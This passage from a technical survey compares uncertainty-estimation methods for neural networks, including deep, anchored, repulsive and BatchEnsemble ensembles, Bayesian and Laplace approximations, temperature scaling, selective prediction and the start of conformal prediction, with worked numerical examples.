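The team tested this on a grid with $N$ rows. The agent drops one row per step and moves left or right, with a small penalty for each move to the right. It can earn a positive total only by moving right every time, which brings a reward of 1 at the end. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts to find that reward, or about a billion for 30 rows. In tests with ensembles of 20 networks and grids of up to 60 rows, only the version with prior functions scaled to large problems, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. It was also the only method that ever earned a positive total on a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart. These tests show that the added disagreement helps exploration, which is indirect evidence about whether it helps spot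 unfamiliar inputs.

Anchored ensembles, from Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, apply the randomness to the weights. Ordinary regularisation pulls all weights towards zero. Here, training pulls the weights $\theta_j$ of each network towards its own random anchor, $\theta_{\text{anc},j}$:

$$\text{Loss}_j = \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - \hat{y}_j \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\bigl\lVert \Gamma^{1/2}(\theta_j - \theta_{\text{anc},j}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

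The diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ sets how strongly each weight is pulled toward its anchor. A weight that the data don't affect stays at its anchor, so it varies across the networks as much as the anchors do.

Pearce and colleagues proved that, if all the distributions involved are Normal, the ensemble has the correct mean but generally too little variance. Suppose a single weight has a prior variance of 1, and the data alone would also determine it with a variance of 1. The correct posterior variance is 0.5, but the anchored ensemble gives 0.25. For a weight that the data don't affect, both variances are 1. The method is therefore most accurate where data are missing, which is where a signal of unfamiliarity has to be accurate. Pearce and colleagues report an advantage over ordinary ensembles. However, Osband and colleagues tried a similar method on the grid task, pulling weights towards their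 random starting values, and found little or no benefit. They suspect that penalizing the weights of a large network does little to control its outputs.

Repulsive ensembles, the method of D'Angelo and Fortuin, push the networks apart during training. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) writes the update for network $f_i$ essentially as

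$$\phi(f_i) = \nabla_{f_i} \log p(f_i \mid D) - \mathcal{R}\bigl(\{\nabla_{f_i} k(f_i, f_j)\}_{j=1}^{M}\bigr)$$

The first term improves the fit to the data $D$. The kernel $k$ is large when two networks are similar, and $\mathcal{R}$ combines the kernel's gradients across the ensemble. Subtracting the second term therefore moves $f_i$ away from the other networks. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that, with a suitable repulsion term, training moves the ensemble towards the true Bayesian posterior.

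Designers can apply the repulsion to weights, internal features, input gradients or outputs, according to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024). Repelling weights may only produce networks that compute the same function with different weights. Repelling outputs avoids this, but the designer has to choose the inputs at which to compare them, a choice that *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls critical. Repulsion on the training inputs competes with fitting the data. Repulsion on unfamiliar inputs requires the designer to supply them, which was also the main difficulty with noise contrastive priors and outlier exposure.

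The epinet, introduced in 2023, avoids the need to train several full networks. It is a small auxiliary network that takes the features of one main network and a random number or vector. Changing the random input changes the prediction, much like switching to another member of an ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg classify it as a shared-backbone method. Because it depends on the main network's features, feature collapse can also prevent it from detecting an unfamiliar input.

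### Cheaper ensembles

Five networks take about five times as much computing to train and run as one, and five times the memory. Running them in parallel saves time but not hardware. Designs that use fewer resources share most of the weights or most of the training among the networks.

Some methods train a network once while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, and save a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) explains that the large steps are meant to move the network from one basin to another. Fort and colleagues tested a method of this kind with three cycles per run. The saved networks differed from each other, but significantly less than networks trained from independent starts.

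BatchEnsemble shares the weights instead. Each layer has one weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ rescales its rows and columns with two learned vectors:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four independent networks need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1.008 million. All the members can also run in a single pass.

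Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that BatchEnsemble uses far fewer resources than a deep ensemble but loses most of the disagreement. They trained the same type of image classifier on CIFAR-10 as a single network, a deep ensemble and a BatchEnsemble, using five random seeds for each. On images of house numbers, average disagreement was 0.277 for the deep ensemble and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. AUROC for telling house numbers from familiar photographs was 0.924 for the deep ensemble, 0.888 for BatchEnsemble and 0.893 for the single network.

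They then compared four-member ensembles of simple digit classifiers. The BatchEnsemble members chose the same class for almost every image, familiar or not, and their weights pointed in almost the same direction. The researchers also proved that the weight settings available to BatchEnsemble occupy zero volume in the space available to independent networks. The proof is weaker evidence than the measurements, because a set with zero volume can still contain very different networks.

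The original BatchEnsemble experiments gave better results, but they used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to these differences, so their result may not hold at larger scale. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) also reports that a simple remedy, starting the members' vectors at right angles to each other, worked no better than starting them with random signs.

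### Disagreement can shrink as networks grow

Measuring only the disagreement between the averages of two ensembles can miss disagreement within each ensemble. If each contains one network that predicts (0.9, 0.1) and one that predicts (0.1, 0.9), both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so the disagreement between the ensembles is zero, although the disagreement within each is 0.368.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a wide network may act like an ensemble that has already averaged away its internal disagreement, because each wide layer adds up the contributions of many units. In an experiment with actual ensembles, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of increasing size. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them shrank and slowly became less useful for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

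To test single networks, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten digit classifiers at several widths and showed them pictures of clothing. The table gives the results for the narrowest networks, an intermediate width and the widest:

| Width of each network | Average disagreement on clothing minus that on digits | AUROC of disagreement, clothing against digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 8× | 0.144 | 0.842 |
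| 128× | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The gap in disagreement fell by almost half, but the ranking improved slightly, so the collapse did not make these ensembles worse at spotting clothing. The collapse would matter to an engineer who set an alarm threshold using small networks and kept it for larger ones. According to Kirsch, however, an earlier study found much worse detection in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10.

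The cause remains uncertain. Kirsch extracted ten subnetworks from one wide digit classifier and recovered much of the disagreement found in a real ensemble. This fits the idea that the wide network contains a hidden ensemble, but doesn't prove it. The subnetworks were also worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's softmax output.

### Would one better network do as well?

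Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that much of an ensemble's benefit is what any better model would provide. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus their disagreement. If disagreement specifically reveals unfamiliar data, then among inputs with the same average uncertainty, the members should disagree more on the unfamiliar ones.

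One study tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks. The networks disagreed more on changed images than on familiar ones. But among inputs with the same average uncertainty, the difference was at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. The individual networks' uncertainty already contained nearly all the information about the change.

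Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of about the same quality. Both improved on a single small network, and largely on the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Across many designs, an ensemble's accuracy and calibration on changed images were what one would expect from a single network with the same results on familiar images.

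Kirsch's results point the same way. At every width, the entropy of the average prediction separated clothing from digits slightly better than disagreement did.

However, Abe and colleagues tested only pictures of familiar classes, such as blurred photographs or photographs from another collection, so their results don't show what happens with new classes or entirely different images. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a deep ensemble was among the methods that clearly beat a single network of the same design at spotting unfamiliar images. But the benchmark didn't include a larger single network as accurate as the ensemble, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

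Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model, since training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They warn more strongly against taking the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty at face value when choosing what data to collect. In the grid task, disagreement did guide an agent to the data it needed, but only after Osband and colleagues had built that disagreement in.

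## Does putting probability distributions on the weights express ignorance?

An ensemble compares five or ten networks, which may all have learned the same rule. In principle, a Bayesian neural network accounts for every setting of the weights that fits the data, including settings that encode rules none of those networks learned.

### Prior, posterior and average

The recipe has three steps:

1. Choose a prior $p(w)$ over the weights. Usually each weight gets an independent Normal distribution with mean zero.
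2. Multiply the prior by the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the observed answers. Rescaled to sum to one, the result is the posterior: $p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$.
3. For a new input, average the predictions of all the networks, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, looks for the single setting with the highest posterior density and ignores the rest.

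In the tank parable, suppose only two networks fit the pictures perfectly, one that classifies by brightness and one that classifies by shape. Because both fit equally well, the posterior keeps their prior proportions. For a sunlit American tank, the brightness network gives "Soviet" a probability of 0.95 and the shape network gives it 0.05. If the prior treats the two rules as equally plausible, the average prediction is 0.5. If it favours brightness by nine to one, the average is 0.86. The Bayesian arithmetic is correct in both cases, but only the equal prior produces a useful warning of uncertainty.

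### What the workable approximations ignore

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a realistic network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest. It moves through the space of weights and visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability, which is far too slow for most uses. The cheaper methods replace the posterior with something simpler:

| Method | Where the distribution comes from | What it ignores |
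|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational layers | Training fits a separate mean and variance for each weight | All correlations between weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The network switches off random units in use, as it did in training, and the predictions vary | Any distribution that random switching can't produce |
| Laplace approximation | A Normal distribution around the trained weights, narrow where the loss curves steeply | Other solutions, and any shape that isn't Normal |
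| SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) | A Normal distribution fitted to the weights the optimizer passes through late in training | Solutions the optimizer doesn't visit |
| Variational last layer | Training fits a distribution for the output layer's weights and single values for the rest | Uncertainty about the features |

Variational methods choose the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\bigr)$$

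The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. Dropout has a similar interpretation, but Osband and colleagues object that duplicating every training example leaves its uncertainty unchanged. In a linear model with a fixed dropout rate and regulariser, the uncertainty doesn't shrink at all with more data.

The Laplace approximation gives the weights the covariance $\Sigma = (H + I/\sigma_0^2)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the curvature of the training loss and $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance. With $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, a single weight that the data constrain with a curvature of 99 gets a variance of 0.01, while a weight that doesn't affect the loss keeps its prior variance of 1. Engineers can compute this covariance after training. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the approximation as a pragmatic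 local estimate around one solution, since the true posterior may have many separate peaks.

A common version also approximates the network as linear in its weights. This approximation can be poor far from the training data, according to *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). Restricting the distribution to the last layer avoids the approximation, because the logits are already linear in those weights. Engineers can also restrict the distribution to other small groups of weights, such as the adapters added to language models.

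### A Gaussian on the last layer limits far-away confidence

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a distribution on the last layer alone is enough to stop confidence from approaching 1 far from the data. They considered two classes and a single logit $f(x) = \mu^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features and $\mu$ the mean of the output weights. If those weights have covariance $\Sigma$, the logit has variance $v(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$. Averaging over the weights gives approximately the same confidence as the adjusted logit

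$$z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v(x)/8}}$$

put through the usual formula, $1/(1 + e^{-|z|})$. The output layer of SNGP makes the same adjustment.

A logit of 10 normally gives a confidence of 0.99995. If its variance is 100, the divisor is 6.35, the adjusted logit is 1.58 and the confidence is 0.83. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to the input, so multiplying the input by ten raises the logit to 100 and the variance to 10,000. The divisor is then 62.7, and the confidence is still 0.83.

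The general bound follows from the same cancellation. The logit is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert$, and the variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The length of the feature vector drops out, and the limiting confidence is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}}, \qquad b = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}$$

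This guarantee can be weak. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$, the ceiling is 0.83 for $\lambda_{\min} = 1$ but 0.9999999 for $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$. The smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which the data have narrowed the distribution most, so the ceiling tends to rise as data accumulate, although the limit for a particular input may be much lower.

Increasing the prior variance lowers confidence both far from the training data and on familiar inputs, where the network may then be underconfident. The adjustment never changes which of the two classes the network picks.

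The theorem holds for any Normal distribution with some variance in every direction, even one not fitted to data, so the bound comes from the spread of the weights and doesn't require the network to have learned where its data lie. The theorem also concerns inputs scaled up without limit, like the overconfidence theorem it was proved in response to. A distribution on the last layer can't undo feature collapse either.

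### Infinitely many features bring confidence down to an even split

Ideally, a two-class classifier's confidence would fall to 0.5 far from the data. It levels off above 0.5 because the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) makes the standard deviation grow faster than the logit.

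Their method adds infinitely many ReLU units with random output weights, whose bends are spread evenly along each input axis. The farther an input is from the origin, the more of these units are active. For one input variable, their combined variance is $s^2|x|^3/3$, where $s$ sets the scale. For several variables, the method averages this quantity over them. The result is the variance of a Gaussian process, so the method can compute it without building the units. It adds this variance to that of a trained network's logits and leaves their means unchanged.

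Suppose the extra variance is 10 at the original input in the example. Scaling the input by ten multiplies this part by 1,000:

| Input scaled by | Logit | Variance without / with the extra units | Confidence without / with the extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 / 110 | 0.83 / 0.82 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 / 20,000 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 million / 11 million | 0.83 / 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million / 10.1 billion | 0.83 / 0.54 |

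The extension also works for $K > 2$ classes, where confidence tends to $1/K$. It assumes that the data lie around the origin, where the extra variance is close to zero. It therefore adds almost no variance in a gap between two groups of training examples on either side of the origin.

### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

Approximations that need little compute are known to handle such gaps poorly. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field inference did well on standard regression datasets but could fail catastrophically when the test examples came from a gap in the training data.

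Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no choice of means and variances can fix this. If the output variance is 0.01 at each of two data clusters, located at −1 and 1, then a mean-field network's variance anywhere between them is at most the sum, 0.02. With Monte Carlo dropout that never drops inputs, it is at most the larger of the two, 0.01.

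The reason is easiest to see when the first-layer weights are fixed. If the output weights $w_i$ are independent and the hidden units have values $h_i(x)$, the output variance is $\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\, h_i(x)^2$ plus a constant. Each $h_i(x)^2$ is flat at zero and then curves upwards, and a sum of such curves can't have a hump. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and so make a hump possible. With HMC, the same small network was much more uncertain between the clusters than at them, so the low uncertainty between them came from the approximation.

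Foong and colleagues also proved that networks with two hidden layers can have almost any pattern of uncertainty, but training didn't find the right one. Both approximations were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters, at every depth tested. When the team started from weights that already had suitable uncertainty in the gap, further training removed it.

They then tested active learning on a dataset about ship engines with 14 input variables. Each model started with five labelled examples and chose 50 more, always taking the one it was most uncertain about. The table gives the typical error on test data, where always predicting the average would score about 1:

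| Method | One hidden layer: chosen / random examples | Four hidden layers: chosen / random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

The shallow mean-field network never picked examples from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, and it ended up performing far worse than when it was trained on randomly chosen examples. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) reports more encouraging results for deep mean-field networks. Uncertainty in the gaps increased with depth, though it didn't fully match HMC.

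Bayesian last layers can have the same problem for a different reason. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that they can drastically underestimate uncertainty in gaps in the data when their features come from ordinary training. The layer can only express uncertainty through those features, and ordinary training doesn't favor features that would allow different predictions in the gaps. One of Lorsung's remedies attaches several temporary outputs to the features and trains them to fit the data but extrapolate differently. The outputs are then discarded, and the Bayesian layer is fitted on the features.

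### Faithful posteriors can do worse than one network

Even if crude approximations lose uncertainty, a more accurate posterior doesn't always cope better when the inputs change. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used HMC to approximate the posteriors of modern image classifiers. On familiar data, the posterior average beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles, but on changed data it did surprisingly badly. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, it got 44% right, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, although it was more than 5 percentage points better on the unaltered photographs.

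*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to weights that the training data do not determine. In the MNIST digits, many pixels near the border are black (zero) in every image. The weights on these pixels never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. In ordinary training, weight decay pulls these weights to zero.

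Suppose there are 100 such pixels and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. If fog or a bright background turns all 100 white, each unit in the first hidden layer of a sampled network receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$, while the units in the ordinary network receive no extra input.

The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. For convolutional networks, the sum only has to be constant within the small patches that the first layer processes. Noise tends to break such patterns, while rotating or shifting an image tends to preserve them, which fits the results. On digits with added fog or brightness, one convolutional Bayesian network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, while an ensemble's stayed above 90%.

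These are failures of accuracy, and it's debatable whether they are also failures to express ignorance. Nothing in the training data shows that a bright border is irrelevant, so disagreement between the sampled networks is arguably justified. But users still get worse answers on images that anyone could read.

SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles largely avoid the problem because they stay close to the solutions that ordinary training finds. They are robust here partly because they approximate the posterior poorly.

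Izmailov and colleagues also replaced the prior with one that gives first-layer weights the covariance $\alpha C + \epsilon I$, where $C$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. Weights on always-black pixels therefore stay near zero. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles in most tests, but they still did worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast. The new prior builds in the assumption that input directions which never varied in training don't matter. That is usually right for the border of a digit image, but it could be wrong for a medical measurement that happened to be constant in the training data.

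### The prior over functions

A prior on weights matters only through the functions it makes likely, and these are hard to guess from the weights. Foong and colleagues describe a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and an independent Normal(0, 1) prior on every weight. Under this prior, the network's output at the origin has a standard deviation of about 1,000, although the task's answers are typically around 1. Dividing the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer avoids this.

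*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues that even exact Bayesian inference does not inherently detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule out $h$, no uncertainty about the function remains, even at inputs far from the data.

Real networks allow many more functions, but their architecture still restricts them. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the output at $10x$ is ten times the output at $x$, whatever the weights are. Data near $x$ therefore also determine the output at $10x$, which is why the confidence in the earlier example stayed at 0.83. The infinite-feature method fixes this by allowing functions that bend again farther out.

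D'Angelo and Henning tested this with infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. Uncertainty followed the density of the training data with cosine units, whose prior closely resembles a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, but not with ReLU units. HMC on ordinary-sized networks gave similar patterns. This is compatible with the result from Foong and colleagues, since a posterior can assign more uncertainty between two clusters than at them and still assign too little elsewhere. The tests used simple two-dimensional data, so they are better evidence that the prior matters than of how badly a large network would do.

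When the true function was periodic, a prior that favoured periodic functions halved the squared error on test data compared with an RBF prior, from 0.029 to 0.014, but it also made the model confident far outside the data. That confidence is justified if the pattern continues there, but such a model can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The prior matters much less on familiar data. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that predictions were similar across priors of several shapes and widths. A good test score therefore can't show that the prior is suitable for unfamiliar inputs.

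### Choosing the prior in 2025 and 2026

How to choose a prior properly is still an open question, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). Most research still puts priors on weights, as *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

One difficulty is that different weights can represent the same function. In a network with one hidden ReLU unit, $f(x) = c \max(0, ax)$, the settings $a = c = 1$ and $a = 10$, $c = 0.1$ give identical outputs. But if both weights have the same small variance $s^2$, the variance of the output for positive $x$ is about $s^2x^2(a^2 + c^2)$, which is about 50 times as large for the second setting.

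Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, made 20 copies of a trained classifier of clothing pictures, rescaling the weights in each without changing its outputs. They then fitted a standard Laplace approximation to each copy, choosing the prior's width automatically from the training data. The resulting probabilities differed by up to 0.26 between copies. The differences disappeared when Pal and Rai first converted every copy to one standard scaling.

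The conversion also helped a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The network was 77% accurate, but standard Laplace gave it an average confidence of only 53%. Converting to the standard scaling raised this to 64% and cut the ECE from 0.248 to 0.130. For larger networks with batch normalization, training had already produced a suitable scaling, and the conversion barely changed their predictions.

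Function-space priors, like noise contrastive priors, don't require choosing a distribution over weights. *laplax* (2025), a software package for Laplace approximations, includes FSP-Laplace, which combines the Laplace approximation with a Gaussian-process prior, such as one that favours periodic functions. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) takes its prior from simulations and repeatedly draws new sets of comparison points during training. D'Angelo and Henning liken choosing such points to training on made-up unfamiliar inputs.

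*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on regression problems where the correct uncertainty is known. The problems used the inputs of 13 real datasets, with outcomes generated from three kinds of known prior. Methods did better when the outcomes came from a prior like their own, but the best and worst methods were the same under all three kinds. One of the two best was an SNGP variant. Spectral normalization also improved the Laplace methods, which fits the view that the features limit what a distribution over weights can express.

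The team also trained the methods on white wines and used their epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. Red wines are chemically far from white wines, so the team repeated the test on reds and whites at equal distances from the training data. The reds then differed mainly in their combinations of properties:

| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
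| FSP-Laplace | 0.950 | 0.497 |
| SWAG | 0.910 | 0.488 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |

A classifier trained on both colours of wine reached 0.954 in the second test, so the inputs did contain enough information to tell the colours apart. The four methods that put a distribution around a single network were close to chance or worse, and placing the prior on functions instead of weights didn't solve the problem. The ensemble did better because its members disagreed more on red wines.

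## What can be repaired after training?

Most of the methods so far change how a network is built or trained, so a hospital that has bought a finished network has to rely on post-hoc methods, which are applied after training.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the large image classifiers of the time were overconfident even on familiar images. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature:

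$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers leave the network unchanged and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss, $-\ln p_y$, on labelled examples held out from training. Suppose 100 held-out scans all have the logits 3, 1 and 0, and the correct class is the first for 63 of them, the second for 23 and the third for 14.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
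| 1 (no correction) | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.53, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.93 |

The best temperature is about 2, where the probabilities match the frequencies. The network still answers with the first class.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and finding $T$ took a fraction of a second. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a similar drop for a 50-layer network, from 0.171 to 0.023. Temperature scaling is still the most widely used post-hoc correction, according to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026).

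Other corrections have more freedom:

- Platt scaling, for two classes, replaces the logit $z$ with $az + b$ and fits both numbers.
- Vector scaling gives every class its own multiplier and offset.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function from stated to corrected probabilities that never decreases.

The extra parameters in vector and matrix scaling helped little in the tests by Guo and colleagues. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class. Matrix scaling, which lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones, had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images, and it raised the ECE of the 110-layer network to 0.255.

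### What a correction can change

With two classes, confidence equals $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/T})$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the logits and $T$ is the temperature. A larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling doesn't change how scans rank by confidence. A doctor who has time to review the ten least certain of 100 scans will see the same ten as before. If the doctor instead reviews every scan with confidence below 0.9, scaling may change how many scans that includes, but they will still be the lowest in the original ranking.

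Platt scaling can change how scans rank by confidence, because $b$ shifts every logit towards the same class. With $a = b = 1$, two scans with logits 1 and −1.5 get new logits of 2 and −0.5. The first scan's confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.88, and the second's falls from 0.82 to 0.62. Because the offset is the same for every scan, it corrects an overall bias towards one class but adds no information about either scan.

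With three or more classes, temperature scaling can also change the order. The following example is equivalent to one from Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*:

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 3, 2.9, 0 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Raising the temperature brings the class probabilities closer together. For the first input, the probabilities of the other two classes rise a lot, but for the second input, the probability of the second most likely class has very little room to rise.

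Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are extremely rare because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, because any pair whose confidences cross at a temperature between 1 and the fitted value ends up swapped, as would many pairs with similar logits. Their experiments are better evidence that the swaps matter little.

### An error budget for selective prediction

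Rabanser and Papernot compare a model with an ideal that answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, the ideal's accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 up to $c = a$ and $a/c$ beyond that. The ten-scan example in the first section had an accuracy of 60% overall and 80% at half coverage. The ideal would reach 100% there, so the gap is 0.2. They attribute the gap to five sources:

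| Source | What it covers | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Cases whose answer the input doesn't determine | Nothing, for the given inputs, though repeated labelling helps to measure it |
| Approximation | A model too simple for the task | A larger or better pretrained model |
| Ranking | Answering the wrong cases first | A score that puts cases in a better order |
| Sampling | Chance variation in a finite test set | More test data |
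| Optimization and shift | Imperfect training, and data that differ from the training data | Better training, adapting to the new data |

Suppose a model's answers to four cases have chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 of being right, and it may answer only two. Answering the first two gives the best average accuracy, 0.85. If the model is most confident about the cases with chances of 0.9 and 0.6, it answers those instead and averages 0.75, a ranking error of 0.10. A correction that keeps the order of the model's confidence scores doesn't change this error, because the model still answers the same two cases.

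The five terms are meant to give an upper limit on the gap, but the published definition of the approximation term is wrong. With two classes, the term is zero for a model that always answers "class 1", even if that answer has only a 10% chance of being right on every input. At 10% coverage, this model's gap is 0.9, while the five terms add up to 0.1 apart from sampling error. Defining the term by comparing the model's answer with the best possible one fixes this. The conclusion about calibration doesn't depend on the upper limit, because a correction that keeps cases in the same order of confidence accepts the same cases at every coverage.

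In experiments on CIFAR-100 with three network designs, temperature scaling reduced the ECE each time but left the gap largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. Some corrections make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives all cases in a range the same corrected confidence, so the choice among them is left to chance. Isotonic regression also creates ties because it has flat steps.

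### Why a correction for familiar data doesn't carry over

The temperature depends only on the held-out logits and labels. If those come from one scanner, the fitted temperature is the same whether the network misclassifies 5% or 50% of the images from another scanner. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution.

A model can be well calibrated on familiar data but overconfident on data from other sources. A 2023 cancer study compared four versions of a network that uses gene activity to identify where a cancer started. On familiar samples, all four were about 97% accurate and had almost no overconfidence, so a temperature fitted to those samples would have corrected little. On samples from other sources, including many from tumours that had spread, accuracy was between 80% and 82%. The expected calibration error (ECE) on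 these samples was 0.16 for the ordinary network but only 0.05 for an ensemble with dropout and spectral normalization.

Uncertainty thresholds had the same problem. The study set them so that the accepted answers were 97.5% to 99% accurate on familiar samples. With the same thresholds, accuracy on the new samples was on average 9.2 percentage points lower for the ordinary network and 4.3 points lower for the network with dropout and spectral normalization. Some of the new samples were of cancer types missing from the training data, so every answer on those samples was wrong.

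Tests of temperature scaling itself support the same conclusion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures on clear satellite images. With those temperatures, networks pretrained on such images had an average ECE of 0.40 under simulated cloud. Hekler and colleagues found that a correction can even worsen a network's calibration under severe shifts.

Labelled examples from the new setting can supply information the model lacks. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier of harmful text, scored by macro F1, an average over categories that penalizes both misses and false alarms. On a new collection of texts, it scored 0.178 without correction and about 0.22 with Platt scaling or isotonic regression fitted on familiar text. A later version reached 0.699 with temperatures and decision thresholds fitted on 172 labelled examples from the new collection.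 The versions differ, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true one. A common version for classifiers has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that the network didn't train on.
2. Score each example by $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is high if the network gave the true class a low probability.
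3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and find $q$, the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score.
4. For a new input, return every class with a probability of at least $1 - q$.

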